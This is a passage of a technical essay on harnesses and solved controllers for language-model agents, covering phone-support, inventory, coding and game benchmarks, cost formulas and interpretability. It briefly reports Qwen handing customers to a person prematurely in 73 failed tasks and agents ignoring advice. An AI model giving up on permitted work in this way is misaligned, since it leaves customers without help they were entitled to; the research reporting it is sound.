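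Vatsa and Eiers built three versions of their controller, each fixing problems found in the previous one. They tested each version on 114 tasks drawn at random after the code was final. The table shows the number of tasks solved, with the average number of model calls per conversation in brackets.

| Test set | Qwen3.8-27B alone | Qwen with controller | Claude Opus 5.5 alone | Opus with controller |
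|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 (17.9) | 94 (4.2) | 111 (15.6) | 114 (0.43) |
| 2 | 31 (18.4) | 102 (4.9) | 111 (17.0) | 113 (0.61) |
| 3 | 33 (20.9) | 109 (1.5) | 110 (16.9) | 112 (0.25) |

Qwen gained between 42 and 76 tasks, far more than chance could explain. Vatsa and Eiers had publicly set a target for the first version: Qwen with the controller would match Opus alone. That version missed the target by 15 percentage points, and the third version came within one task of it. Opus had few failures left to fix, so its gain of two or three tasks could be luck. The large effect for Opus was that model calls fell from about 16 per conversation to fewer than one.

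Qwen's gain depends heavily on which model plays the customer. In the table, the customer was another copy of Qwen3.8-27B, and Qwen alone solved 27% of the full test set 2. When Opus played the customer on 64 of those tasks, Qwen solved 45 (70%) alone and 63 (98%) with the controller. The gain was therefore 28 percentage points instead of 62, probably because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes as the customer. Barres and colleagues found errors by their own simulated customer in 16% of conversations, including critical errors in 6%. Real customers might be clearer than a small model in some ways and much less predictable in others.

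### Why the order of the checks hardly mattered

In phone support, the solver mainly produced an order for the checks, but this order didn't explain the gain. Vatsa and Eiers ran Qwen with the same controller on test set 2 using three orders. Qwen completed 102 of 114 tasks with the solved order, 103 with the order in the benchmark's own troubleshooting guide, and 97 with a random order. The five-task difference between the solved and random orders could be due to chance.

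The fault rates help explain this result. The table lists the nine checks for picture messaging whose faults occurred in the training tasks. The solver ranked checks by probability per turn within each of the guide's three stages, so roaming comes third even though it has the highest score. The last column shows when Opus, working alone, first asks about each fault.

| Check, in solved order | Share of tasks with the fault | Customer turns | Probability per turn | Position in Opus's order |
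|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane mode | 49% | 1.09 | 0.45 | 1 |
| SIM card | 50% | 2.86 | 0.18 | 3 |
| Roaming | 74% | 1.20 | 0.61 | 8 |
| Data usage | 51% | 1 (assumed) | 0.51 | never |
| Mobile data | 50% | 1.36 | 0.37 | 2 |
| Network setting | 51% | 1.60 | 0.32 | 6 |
| Wi-Fi calling | 53% | 1.03 | 0.52 | 9 |
| Picture-message settings | 53% | 1.10 | 0.48 | 7 |
| App permissions | 70% | 1.84 | 0.38 | 12 |

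Most faults each occur in about half the tasks, because the benchmark combines faults instead of sampling real customers. A typical customer has several, and the conversation can't end until all of them are fixed. App permissions come last in the solved order, but 70% of customers have that fault, so most conversations go through the whole list anyway. In a real support centre, where a few faults might account for most calls, a good order could save much more.

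The ranking rule is also slightly wrong for customers with several faults. If the faults occur independently, the swapping argument gives a ranking by odds per turn, (*p*/(1 − *p*))/*c*, instead of probability per turn. This would move app permissions to the front of the third stage, but by the figures in the table it would save only about a tenth of a turn per customer. Before asking about roaming, Opus asks about two faults that never occurred in training, and it still solves almost every task, which also suggests that order matters little for success.

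The solved policy's order of checks was designed to save customer turns, so success is an odd measure of it, but the policy doesn't look better on turns either. On test set 3, customers sent an average of 33.7 messages when Qwen ran with the controller and 28.2 when Opus worked alone. One reason is that the controller asks for one check per message, while Opus can combine several. The solver found a good order for separate checks, but it couldn't combine them because nobody had listed that as a move.

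The gain in tasks solved came mainly from carrying out every relevant check and not giving up early. Without the controller, Qwen failed 81 tasks in test set 3, and in 73 of them it handed the customer to a person when the controller would still have had something to try. With the controller, it solved 69 of those 73. An earlier controller that only blocked premature hand-offs raised Qwen's success rate by 12 percentage points on one set of tasks and 20 on another. A simpler rule that blocked every hand-off unless it could find a reason for one in the written policy did just as well. But blocking hand-offs accounts for only part of the improvement, because the full controller also keeps track of the remaining checks and carries them out. The full controller solved 90 of the 114 tasks in test set 2 even without a model.

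Most of this needs a reliable checklist more than a mathematical solution. The solver helps more clearly in ordering stock, where Vatsa and Eiers attribute about half of the gain to the solved decision rule. But a model may also write a good rule for that kind of problem. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave language models general descriptions of problems in stock control, queueing and choosing which products to offer, and asked for algorithms that would work across many cases. The algorithms from the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched or beat the best existing methods on almost all of the unseen test cases. These problems were already precisely described, whereas for a support agent, someone first has to decide what counts as a state, which moves are available and what penalty each one carries.

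## Is it enough to tell the model the rule?

In phone support, most of the controller's benefit came from carrying out every relevant check on a list. An engineer could avoid building a controller by writing the list into the prompt for the model to follow, or by training the model on examples of good support conversations.

### The same policy in the prompt and in code

Vatsa and Eiers tested the prompt version on the 114 tasks of their second test set. They gave Qwen3.8-27B a checklist with the solved order of checks and the steps of each procedure, such as taking a payment. A longer version added the exact wording of every message the controller would send. They also tried the benchmark's own plan, which lists the actions each task requires. This plan is effectively an answer key, which no real support agent would have. "Thinking" in the table means the model reasons at length before it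 replies.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved, of 114 | Model calls per conversation | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 | 174,000 |
| Qwen, thinking | 62 | 18.7 | 197,000 |
| Checklist in the prompt | 69 | 23.1 | 232,000 |
| Checklist and message templates | 99 | 19.4 | 206,000 |
| Checklist, thinking | 103 | 19.5 | 205,000 |
| Benchmark's action plan | 106 | 18.0 | 177,000 |
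| Controller | 102 | 4.9 | 59,000 |
| Controller, thinking on uncovered turns | 112 | 0.76 | 8,000 |

With thinking turned off, the plain checklist more than doubled the number of tasks Qwen solved, but Qwen still solved 33 fewer than with the controller. Adding the message templates closed nearly all of that gap. The templates supplied wording but no new decisions, so Qwen may often have picked the right next check but explained it badly to the customer. With thinking turned on, Qwen solved 103 tasks with the checklist and 112 with the controller. This is the fairest comparison in the table, and the difference is probably not due to chance.

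The gap also depends on which model plays the customer. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Qwen as the customer on the same tasks, Qwen with thinking and the checklist solved all 114. On the third test set, with Qwen as the customer again, it solved 105, while the controller solved 109 without thinking and 110 with thinking, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

The difference in model use is much clearer. Every prompted version made 18 to 23 model calls per conversation, since the model still handled every turn. With thinking enabled for both, the checklist used about 26 times as many tokens as the controller. Thinking reduced the controller's calls from 4.9 to 0.76, probably because better replies brought the conversation back to states the controller could handle.

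While four of the prompt tests were still running, Vatsa and Eiers wrote down how they would present the results. If the best of the four solved fewer than 67 tasks, the paper would lead with the difference between knowing a policy and executing it. Otherwise it would lead with cost. The action plan solved 106 and even the plain checklist solved 69, so the paper leads with cost. These results suggest that telling a model the policy can nearly match executing it in accuracy, but not in cost. Phone support also favours written instructions, because following a checklist requires no arithmetic.

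### Training the policy into the weights

Training changes the model itself. Vatsa and Eiers fine-tuned Qwen on 207 conversations in which Opus solved training tasks, which took about four and a half hours on one GPU. On the third test set, the trained model solved 100 of 114 tasks, compared with 31 for the untrained model on the same day. The controller with the untrained model solved 109 tasks and needed 1.5 model calls per conversation, while the trained model still needed 17.6. The 95% interval for the controller's advantage in accuracy over the trained model is about 1 to 16 percentage points.

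Qwen was copying Opus here rather than the solved policy, so it might have learned more from conversations run by the controller. But any trained model needs retraining when the support centre changes its written policy, and it still has to be called on every turn.

Training can also target rule-following directly. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewarding it mainly for how closely it followed a set procedure. The tasks were artificial workflows with loops, branches and required orders of tool calls. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. But the trained model solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching, even though the benchmark generates the correct answers to those tasks with an ordinary Python function.

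### Advice that agents ignore

In the clearest case of ignored advice, a coding agent repairing bugs in SymPy, a Python mathematics library, followed only 6.5% of the suggestions to stop working that it received from an early controller by Vatsa and Eiers. The researchers had forecast that the suggestions would save 42.4% of the agent's tokens, but they saved 9.1%. A version that stopped the agent directly saved 36.5%. The agent's success rate was 40.0% with these enforced stops and 43.3% without them, a difference well within chance. However, more than half of the 36.5% saving came from 12 runs that ended at the first step, and abandoning tasks that early is not a useful way to save tokens.

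An agent can also have good reasons to depart from its instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 21,120 runs in which coding agents repaired software, most with a written plan in the prompt. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. All four models solved more issues with this plan than without one, and repeating it every five steps helped further. But GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, and its successful runs followed the plan no more closely than its failed ones. Agents did worse with a plan that left out a useful step than with no plan. These models are fairly old by now, so newer ones may follow plans differently.

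In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) ran a more controlled test of how strongly a rule has to influence an agent. A simulated user gives the agent a purchasing project with up to 18 steps, some of which depend on others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished steps again. The agent must do each step once, unless the user cancels it or explicitly orders a repeat, and a single error fails the whole project.

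The researchers compared four arrangements, keeping the model and the projects the same. In the first, the agent had only the project brief and the conversation so far. In the second, it also had an accurate checklist of finished, blocked and cancelled steps. In the third, code worked out what the current request required and gave the agent the result, for example that a step was already done. In the fourth, code did the same and also rejected any action that broke the rules. The table shows the share of 128 ten-step projects that each model completed without an error.

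| What the agent received | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction on each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction and enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist helped less than one might expect. In one project, Qwen3-235B wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again. Specific instructions worked much better, though how much they helped depended on whether the model followed them. On larger projects, at turns designed to induce a mistake, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85.4% of the instructions, Qwen3-235B followed 94.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed 100%. This fits the poker experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, where a blunt instruction to apply the rule mechanically removed only about half of the misapplications.

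Enforcement scores so well partly by design. A program that tried to carry out every request scored 99% behind the same code. The advantage of enforcement over instructions is also less certain than it looks in the table. The main scoring method counts a step as done if the agent quotes the step's completion code while refusing to do it. Under a more lenient method, the difference for Qwen3-235B was no longer significant.

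A warning seems to work better when it comes with a refusal. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's tests, code blocked a tool call that broke the procedure and explained why, but let the call through if the agent repeated it, which agents rarely did. Blocking the first attempt raised the average compliance score for five of seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87. The other two models already followed the procedures well, and their scores fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.83 and from 0.91 to 0.90.

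### Demonstrations without changes to the harness

Che and colleagues tested whether advice from expert play could replace a search for a better harness. They had records of nine human games of Balatro, covering 3,080 decisions. The records were about 68 times the length that fitted into one model call, so they had Claude Opus 4.7 summarise them in two ways. In the first, it wrote a summary of up to 500 words for each game, and the agent saw all nine. In the second, it wrote a summary for each stage of the game, and the agent saw only the one for its current stage. They did the same for Slay the Spire 2, and in both games they left the rest of the starting harness unchanged.

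| Use of the demonstrations | Balatro, held-out (average round) | Slay the Spire 2, held-out (average floor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.83 | 18.17 |
| Summaries of whole games | 16.17 | 18.17 |
| Summaries by stage | 16.83 | 14.67 |
| Search for harness changes | 20.00 | 28.83 |

Neither kind of summary improved the held-out results in either game. The stage summaries raised the Balatro average from 17.00 to 20.56 on the development seeds, which the experts had played, but not on new seeds. In Slay the Spire 2, the agent with stage summaries never cleared the first act.

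These results count against only two ways of summarising, each tested on six held-out games, and better advice might well have helped. The comparison is also uneven, because the search could revise its harnesses while nobody revised the summaries. And the successful harness doesn't show that code has to make the decisions. Runs that cleared the first act of Slay the Spire 2 made a median of 334 model calls, so the model was still choosing most of the actions. The search may have helped by adding guidance that appeared only in the right situations, like the rules about when to save money in Balatro.

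### When is text enough?

Stating the rule in one sentence can be enough for a strong model. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' projects, the brief didn't say that each step should be done only once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking completed 16 of 32 projects without an error. Adding the rule raised that to all 32. Without thinking, the model improved only from 4 to 11. On airline support tasks from τ²-Bench, text describing the state of the task helped Qwen3-235B almost as much as enforcing the airline's policy in code. The model succeeded 39% of the time alone, 52% with the text, and 54% with the code.

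Longer procedures are harder for a model to follow from text. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a capable model will usually follow a three-step recipe, but that beyond some point each added rule leaves the model less attention for the others. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, provide some evidence for this from 11 workplace procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods and assigning patients to care programmes. They compared the original instructions, a clearer rewrite, a program written by a coding agent, and the output of their own compiler. The compiler splits a procedure into small steps and uses a Python script to control their order. Models still do the work in many of the steps. The table shows the average percentage of cases resolved.

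| Form of the procedure | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62 | 46 | 60 |
| Rewritten text | 66 | 46 | 76 |
| Program by a coding agent | 73 | 73 | 72 |
| Compiled steps | 85 | 82 | 85 |

The averages combine very different results. For fulfilling orders, GPT-OSS-120B resolved none of the cases from text and 90% with either kind of code, whereas Qwen3-235B resolved 90% with every form. On the medical procedure, the coding agent's program resolved only 8% to 12% of cases, far fewer than the models resolved from the original text. In warehouse inspection, Qwen3-235B resolved 80% of cases from text but 50% with either kind of code. The code versions scored exactly 50% with all three models, so they may encode a reading of the procedure that is wrong in half of the cases. Xu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to steps that need judgment.

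Zhang and colleagues found the same limit on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices when a situation calls for something it had planned to do. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 when shown a record of its plans, and 0.70 to 0.72 in the two setups where code gave instructions or enforced them. With Qwen3.6-35B, code that determined when to act and enforced the result blocked about 22 of the model's choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

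Giving the model the rules as text is therefore a sensible first choice when a strong model has only a few rules to follow, or when applying them takes judgment that code can't supply. It is also cheaper when there are few conversations. With Opus, Vatsa and Eiers's controller saved $0.48 per conversation, so a controller that cost $1,000 to build would pay for itself after about 2,100 conversations. Code is the better choice for a weak model with a long procedure, for heavy use, and for preventing actions that must never happen. At the turns where a mistake is most likely, even Qwen3-235B followed only 94.8% of instructions, missing about one in 19.

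## When is there almost nothing left for the model to do?

In phone support, the controller solved 90 of 114 tasks without any model. When its rules couldn't parse a customer's message, it asked what was on the phone's screen and continued from the reply. The same method helped little with an agent repairing bugs in SymPy, where the model still had to write almost everything. How much work is left for the model depends mostly on the task and, less predictably, on how good the model is.

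### Which tasks can code handle alone?

Vatsa and Eiers give three conditions for solving an agent's decisions in advance. Someone must be able to list the possible moves. The program must be able to observe the relevant outcomes, so that it can estimate their probabilities. And a finite set of states must distinguish the cases that need different moves.

Ordering stock meets all three conditions. The agent only chooses how much to order, the system records every sale and delivery, and a good order depends on a few quantities, such as the stock on hand and the orders on the way. Repairing a bug doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody can list the possible patches.

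Whether a task has few enough states depends on what each state records. In phone support, a state could record every check made so far. With 14 checks there are 16,384 possible combinations, and agents keep trying new ones. The 1,721 training conversations contained 2,664 different states of this kind, and more than half of the test conversations reached a state that never appeared in training. But the solved policy makes its checks in a fixed order, so the state only needs to record which check comes next. That reduced the number of states to 69.

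There can be many states as long as they recur. Vatsa and Eiers suggest that the method could suit an airline rebooking thousands of passengers after a storm, although they haven't tested anything on that scale.

### Ordering stock without a model

InventoryBench is a set of 1,320 stock-control problems based on real sales from the clothing chain H&M and on artificial data. In each period, an agent decides how much to order without knowing future demand. In some versions, orders take four periods or a random time to arrive. The score rises with the profit margin on sales and falls with the cost of holding stock.

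Vatsa and Eiers's controller estimates the probabilities of future demand and delivery times, simulates possible futures for different order sizes, and picks the best size. It makes no language-model calls. The table compares it with a standard rule from operations research and with the best published result for each type of problem.

| Demand and delivery time | Standard rule | Best published | Controller |
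|---|---|---|---|
| Real, immediate | 0.671 | 0.772 | 0.786 |
| Real, four periods | 0.302 | 0.308 | 0.421 |
| Real, random | 0.210 | 0.353 | 0.454 |
| Artificial, immediate | 0.818 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| Artificial, four periods | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.662 |
| Artificial, random | 0.107 | 0.411 | 0.525 |
| All problems | 0.445 | 0.538 | 0.625 |

The controller leads by 0.10 to 0.11 on problems with delayed deliveries, but by at most 0.014 when deliveries are immediate. Delays make the calculation harder because an order has to cover demand during the wait and allow for stock already on its way.

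The controller outscored even a strong language model. On 60 randomly drawn problems, it scored 0.598, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.559 by itself and 0.560 when it also saw the standard rule's recommendation. The controller's scores may be somewhat too high, though, because InventoryBench has no separate test set, and Vatsa and Eiers developed parts of the controller while looking at results on the whole benchmark.

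### Measuring the decidable share

An engineer can estimate how much of an agent's work code could take over by replaying a draft controller on records of the agent's past work. At each turn, the engineer gives the controller what the agent had seen and checks whether the controller's state determines the content of what the agent sent next. The decidable share is the fraction of turns where it does.

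| Task and agent | Decidable share | Turns matching the controller's next move | Change in model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone support, Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 55–61% | −96% to −99% |
| Phone support, Qwen3.8-27B | 76–80% | 26–31% | −74% to −93% |
| SymPy bugs, Qwen3.8-27B | 15–22% | 1% | −23% |
| Ordering stock | 100% | not measured | no calls needed |

Even on a decidable turn, the controller might have done something different from the model. In phone support, Opus often sent something that the controller could also have sent, but at a different point in the conversation. This did little harm because the order of the checks hardly mattered. In a task where order matters, low agreement would be a reason to find out whether the agent or the controller was right.

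A high share also doesn't mean the controller makes better decisions. Sorting Mozilla's failed tests is fully decidable too, because every turn is a choice from a short list, but the controller there cost about as much as a very simple rule.

The SymPy experiment covered 21 bugs, with three runs on each. The decidable turns were mostly repeats of a test the agent had already written, and the controller carried out only 3% of turns itself. With the controller, the agent solved the bug in 19 of 63 runs, compared with 14 on its own, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent also solved 19 under a rule that stopped it at its first passing test.

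The controller also could not reliably observe outcomes. It relied partly on whether the agent's own script for reproducing the bug now passed, but in 15 of 45 pilot cases a pass was misleading. The decision to stop is easy to put on a list of moves, yet it depended on this unreliable signal.

Customer support can also leave most of the difficult work to the model. On one set of retail tasks, an agent succeeded 61.7% of the time with a controller and 60.0% without one. On another retail set, the agent succeeded in 66 of 80 attempts without a controller, and none of the three controllers tested improved on that. These controllers still left the model to match customers' requests to particular products and payment methods. There were also fewer failures for them to fix than there were with Qwen in phone support.

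### How the remaining turns limit the saving

Vatsa and Eiers express the possible saving as

*R* = 1/(*B*/(*NT*) + *r* + *f* + *a*)

Here *R* is the factor by which the number of calls falls, counting each decision by the model as one call. Building the controller takes the equivalent of *B* calls, spread over *N* conversations with *T* decisions each. Reading a turn into the state takes a fraction *r* of a call. *f* is the share of decisions that still go to the model, and *a* is the share on which the model double-checks the controller.

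With heavy use, the building cost per decision approaches zero and *R* approaches 1/(*r* + *f* + *a*). If *r* and *a* are both 0.02, this limit is about 14 when 3% of decisions go to the model, 7 when 10% do, and 3 when 25% do. Extending the code to handle a few more of those decisions can therefore save more than making the code cheaper.

Vatsa and Eiers illustrate the formula with a controller that has 120 states and four moves in each. They assume that building it takes one model call for each move in each state, or 480 calls, and that each conversation has three decisions. If 10% of decisions go to the model, the controller breaks even after 480/0.86 = 558 decisions, or 186 conversations. Including the calls used to build it, the controller makes deciding 3.3 times cheaper after 1,000 conversations and 6.4 times cheaper after 10,000, close to the limit of 7.

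The decidable share gives a rough value for *f*. In phone support, reading a turn takes about 66 microseconds, so *r* is close to zero. If nothing is double-checked, the formula predicts at most a 50-fold reduction in calls for Opus and a 4- to 5-fold reduction for Qwen. The measured reductions were 28- to 68-fold for Opus and 4- to 14-fold for Qwen. For SymPy, the formula predicts a 1.2- to 1.3-fold reduction, and the measured reduction was 1.3-fold.

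The prediction is good for such a simple formula, but phone support sometimes did better than the supposed limit. One reason is that the controller avoids some of the unusual turns that arise when Qwen runs the conversation, so fewer turns need the model. Counting calls can overstate the saving in money. On the third test set, Opus made 68 times fewer calls but cost only 41 times less, because the remaining calls were more expensive than average.

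### Running actions the model has already chosen

In coding tasks, the current state rarely determines the next action, but the model may have chosen several steps in advance. After writing a program, it may already be able to specify the commands that will compile and test it. An ordinary harness calls the model again after every result, even when the next command is obvious.

*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these calls by having the model write later actions along with its next one. The model gives the exact arguments for each later action and the conditions for running it. For example, the test command may run only if compilation succeeds. Code checks the conditions as results arrive and runs the next action without calling the model. If no stored action meets its conditions, the code calls the model again. Code therefore decides only whether to run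 actions the model has already chosen.

They added this system to two coding harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and DeepSeek Harness, and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. Each cell shows the result without the system, then with it.

| Test and harness | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Codex | 90.8% → 90.8% | 66,700 → 47,000 | 5.35 → 5.09 |
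| HumanEval, DeepSeek | 71.4% → 85.7% | 96,300 → 11,600 | 9.73 → 4.23 |
| MBPP, Codex | 91.8% → 90.7% | 129,600 → 49,200 | 6.93 → 5.40 |
| MBPP, DeepSeek | 90.3% → 91.8% | 54,000 → 10,600 | 6.35 → 4.23 |

Skipped calls explain only part of these savings. With Codex on HumanEval, calls fell by 5% while tokens fell by 30%. The new system also shortens the text the model receives and changes how a run finishes, and the totals include the effects of these changes.

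A separate experiment on 257 MBPP problems better isolates the effect of the stored actions. The model wrote them in both versions, but code ran them in only one. Running them in code reduced tokens by 19%, from 16,190 to 13,170 per problem. The agent also solved four fewer problems, which could be chance.

The amount of work that code can take over this way varies widely. On GAIA2, a set of simulated assistant tasks, code ran only 1.4% of actions without the model. Code can run most of the actions needed to fill in long forms, because the model can read the screen once and decide what to enter in many fields. On 96 forms that each needed 9 to 13 operations, the full system made 186 model requests, compared with 689 for a version that could run only one stored action from each plan.

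### What keeps the model in the loop?

Opponents make it hard to solve decisions in advance, because the best move with the same cards and bets can depend on who the opponent is. Vatsa and Eiers also acknowledge that people who often deal with a fixed policy could learn how it decides and exploit it. The policies that AutoHarness wrote to play without a model were all for one-player games.

In *PokerSkill*, expert-written rules sort hands into 23 classes, recognise about 60 betting patterns and produce a short list of reasonable actions, from which the model picks one. The opponent was the same strong poker program that beat every language model in Provost and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows average losses in big blinds per hundred hands, with standard errors.

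| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 ± 2.5 | 5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 ± 2.8 | 8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 ± 4.4 | 8.0 ± 2.9 |
| No model | n/a | 13.2 ± 1.9 |

GPT-5.5 and the rules each lost 13.2 big blinds on their own, but together they lost less than half as much. The combination's advantage over the rules alone is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real. For the two Claude models, the combination's advantage over the rules alone could be due to chance.

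However, the version without a model was a weak test of what code can do, because it always took the first action on the list, even though the rules don't rank the actions. A program that compared them might have done better. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't isolate how much the rules and the model each contribute. The opponent also aims for equilibrium play, so these results don't show how much an adaptive player could exploit the rules.

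The model is also still needed to invent new kinds of move, because a solver can choose only from the moves on its list. Vatsa and Eiers suggest watching how the model handles unfamiliar states and adding to the list any approach that keeps working. A fault that no past customer had is less of a problem, because the troubleshooting guide already includes a check for it, which the controller eventually runs.

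The most common reason to keep the model is to write content. A fixed instruction for switching off airplane mode suits nearly every customer, but each bug needs its own patch. Even in phone support, the model answers questions the templates don't cover.

### Do stronger models make the code unnecessary?

Many engineers expect to remove this kind of code as models improve. In a letter in The Batch's *Ling-1T Leads Non-Reasoning Performance, MCP Poses Security Risks, California Regulates AI*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls "ripping out scaffolding and letting the LLM do more" a very common pattern. For example, an agent that writes research reports may once have needed a separate step to clean up web pages, or fixed rules for choosing which pages to fetch. A better model can choose the pages itself and work from the messy text, which also avoids the errors the cleaning step introduced.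 Ng suggests looking for workflows where every step performs well but the overall result is still worse than a person's, since the steps may be too rigid.

Ng argues from experience rather than measurements, and his examples involve judgment. For instance, a rule for picking useful web pages is a crude substitute for reading them. But when code computes a probability or tracks unfinished checks, a better model can at best match the code's correct answer.

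*Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) provides some evidence on how the benefit changes with model strength. Its system, Life-Harness, uses an agent's failures to improve its harness. It clarifies tool descriptions, retrieves advice for the current task, checks and repairs actions before they run, and steps in when the agent repeats itself. Xu, Wen and Li developed harnesses using the small model Qwen3-4B and reused them with other models. The table shows average success in seven environments, including household tasks, databases and customer support. The last column gives the gain as a share of the possible improvement.

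| Model | Without Life-Harness | With Life-Harness | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 64.5% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 78.8% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.0% | 81.4% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 78.8% | 14% |

The three strong models gained much less, only partly because they had less room to improve. But the search built the harness from the small model's mistakes, so a harness built from a strong model's mistakes might help that model more. Life-Harness also mixes written advice with code. The code that checks actions seems to have mattered a lot for the small model in airline support, where removing it cut the success rate from 60% to about 23%.

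The pattern was different on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks across several apps. Qwen3-4B improved only from 1.8% to 5.3%, while the much stronger Qwen3.6-35B went from 54.4% to 73.7%. The small model may have been too weak for these tasks even with the harness. A harness may help most when a model can do the task but still makes avoidable mistakes. The test had just 57 tasks, so each model's gain is uncertain.

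With a stronger model, token savings don't shrink as consistently as accuracy gains. Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests with MiMo-v2.6-pro, which solved 96.9% of the HumanEval problems in the unmodified DeepSeek Harness. Their system raised this by only one percentage point but still cut tokens by 62%. On MBPP, it cut tokens in DeepSeek Harness by 18%, compared with 80% for the weaker model. But in Codex, it saved a larger share of tokens with MiMo than with the weaker model on both sets of problems.

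Phone support is the clearest case of code saving money where the model was already accurate. Opus solved almost every task alone, and the controller cut the cost per conversation from $0.43–$0.49 to about one or two cents. On the first test set, 82 of 114 conversations needed no model calls. Customers' total waiting time fell from 78 seconds to 2.5 seconds, although up to half of the original 78 seconds may have come from the interface Vatsa and Eiers used to reach Opus.

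The stronger model also had less left to do in phone support, since Opus with the controller made far fewer calls per conversation than Qwen. The controller handled the same kinds of turn for both models, but Opus was probably better at bringing an unusual conversation back to a state the controller recognised. In Liar's Dice, by contrast, Che and colleagues thought their search had left more of the judgment to the stronger model.

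Whether a controller is worth building depends on prices as well as capability. If model calls cost a tenth as much, a $1,000 controller for Opus would pay for itself after about 21,000 conversations instead of 2,100. But better coding models should also make controllers cheaper to build.

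## Does the agent become easier to understand?

When ordinary code makes a decision, an engineer can read the code to see how. Whether that makes the agent easier to understand depends on whether the engineer wants to predict its next action, find the reason for a past one, or change its behaviour in a particular way.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) pointed out that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning and distinguished several properties that people use the word for. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs to its output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, number and step has an intuitive explanation. Simulatability mostly helps people predict what a model will do, while decomposability mostly helps them find the reasons for what it does and change it.

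A person with a calculator can work out whether Qwen's Liar's Dice program will challenge a bid, but its 30% threshold comes with no explanation.

Size affects both properties. Lipton argued that rules and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, because a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his terms and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

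### History: policies written as programs

The hope that code would make agents understandable is older than language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards how to act, and the resulting policy is usually a neural network. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, looked for policies in the form of short programs instead. They first trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved like it. In plain terms, one of the programs for controlling acceleration was:

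```
if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line: target = 0.44
otherwise: target = 0.40
acceleration =  3.97 × (target − engine speed now)
             +  0.01 × (sum of recent gaps between target and engine speed)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed now)
```

The program uses two of the 29 available sensors. A reader can see that it sets a higher target engine speed when the car is centred on the track, and a control engineer would recognise the standard form of the last three lines. The values 3.97 and 48.79 are harder to explain, because an automatic search tuned them to make the program imitate the network.

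Verma and colleagues could also use software-verification tools to check properties of their programs. The programs drove more smoothly than the network and transferred better to new tracks, but they did not perform as well overall. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) shows a similar trade-off in recognising when an animal is sniffing. A very short program was easy to read but inaccurate, while a deeper one performed about as well as a neural network but was harder to interpret.

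### What a person can check when code decides

Understanding improves most clearly when a solver computes the agent's policy from stated costs. Phone support has only 69 states, so a supervisor could read the agent's move in each one before it talks to a customer. The supervisor could also test the policy against a written requirement, such as never closing a case before the customer reports that the phone works. Vatsa and Eiers suggest measuring the share of states in which a policy makes an important move without involving a person, as researchers do for access-control rules, but leave this to later work.

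The reason for a past action is also easier to find. If the controller logs its state on each turn, an engineer can look up the rule that applied and run it again with the same result, whereas a language model may choose differently the second time.

Stated costs also give people something specific to dispute. Lipton discussed proposed European rules that would let people contest automated decisions. He concluded that a useful explanation must rest on claims that could be false, and must offer a way to change the decision if those claims are false.

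The thresholds for Mozilla's failed tests meet that standard because they are calculated from stated estimates of wasted time. If a developer shows that a missed fault wastes four hours instead of two, the threshold for dismissing a failure falls from 12.5% to 6.25% without any new data. The 75% threshold for withdrawing a change stays the same because it doesn't depend on that estimate. If the team instead used a prompt to ask a model to be more careful about missed faults, they would have to run the agent to find out which decisions changed.

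However, some solved policies can't be read as a table. The stock controller simulates possible futures before each order, so a person can understand its method but has to run it to learn how much it will order. In the SymPy experiment, the controller relied on a small fine-tuned classifier to identify the coding agent's phase of work, and that classifier isn't readable code.

### Readable rules without reasons

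A program can be easy to read and still hard to understand. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined programs from FunSearch, a well-known system in which a language model evolves code. The task is to pack items into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. In one version, each bin holds 150 units and item sizes range from 20 to 100. The evolved program gives every bin a score and puts the item in the bin with the highest one:

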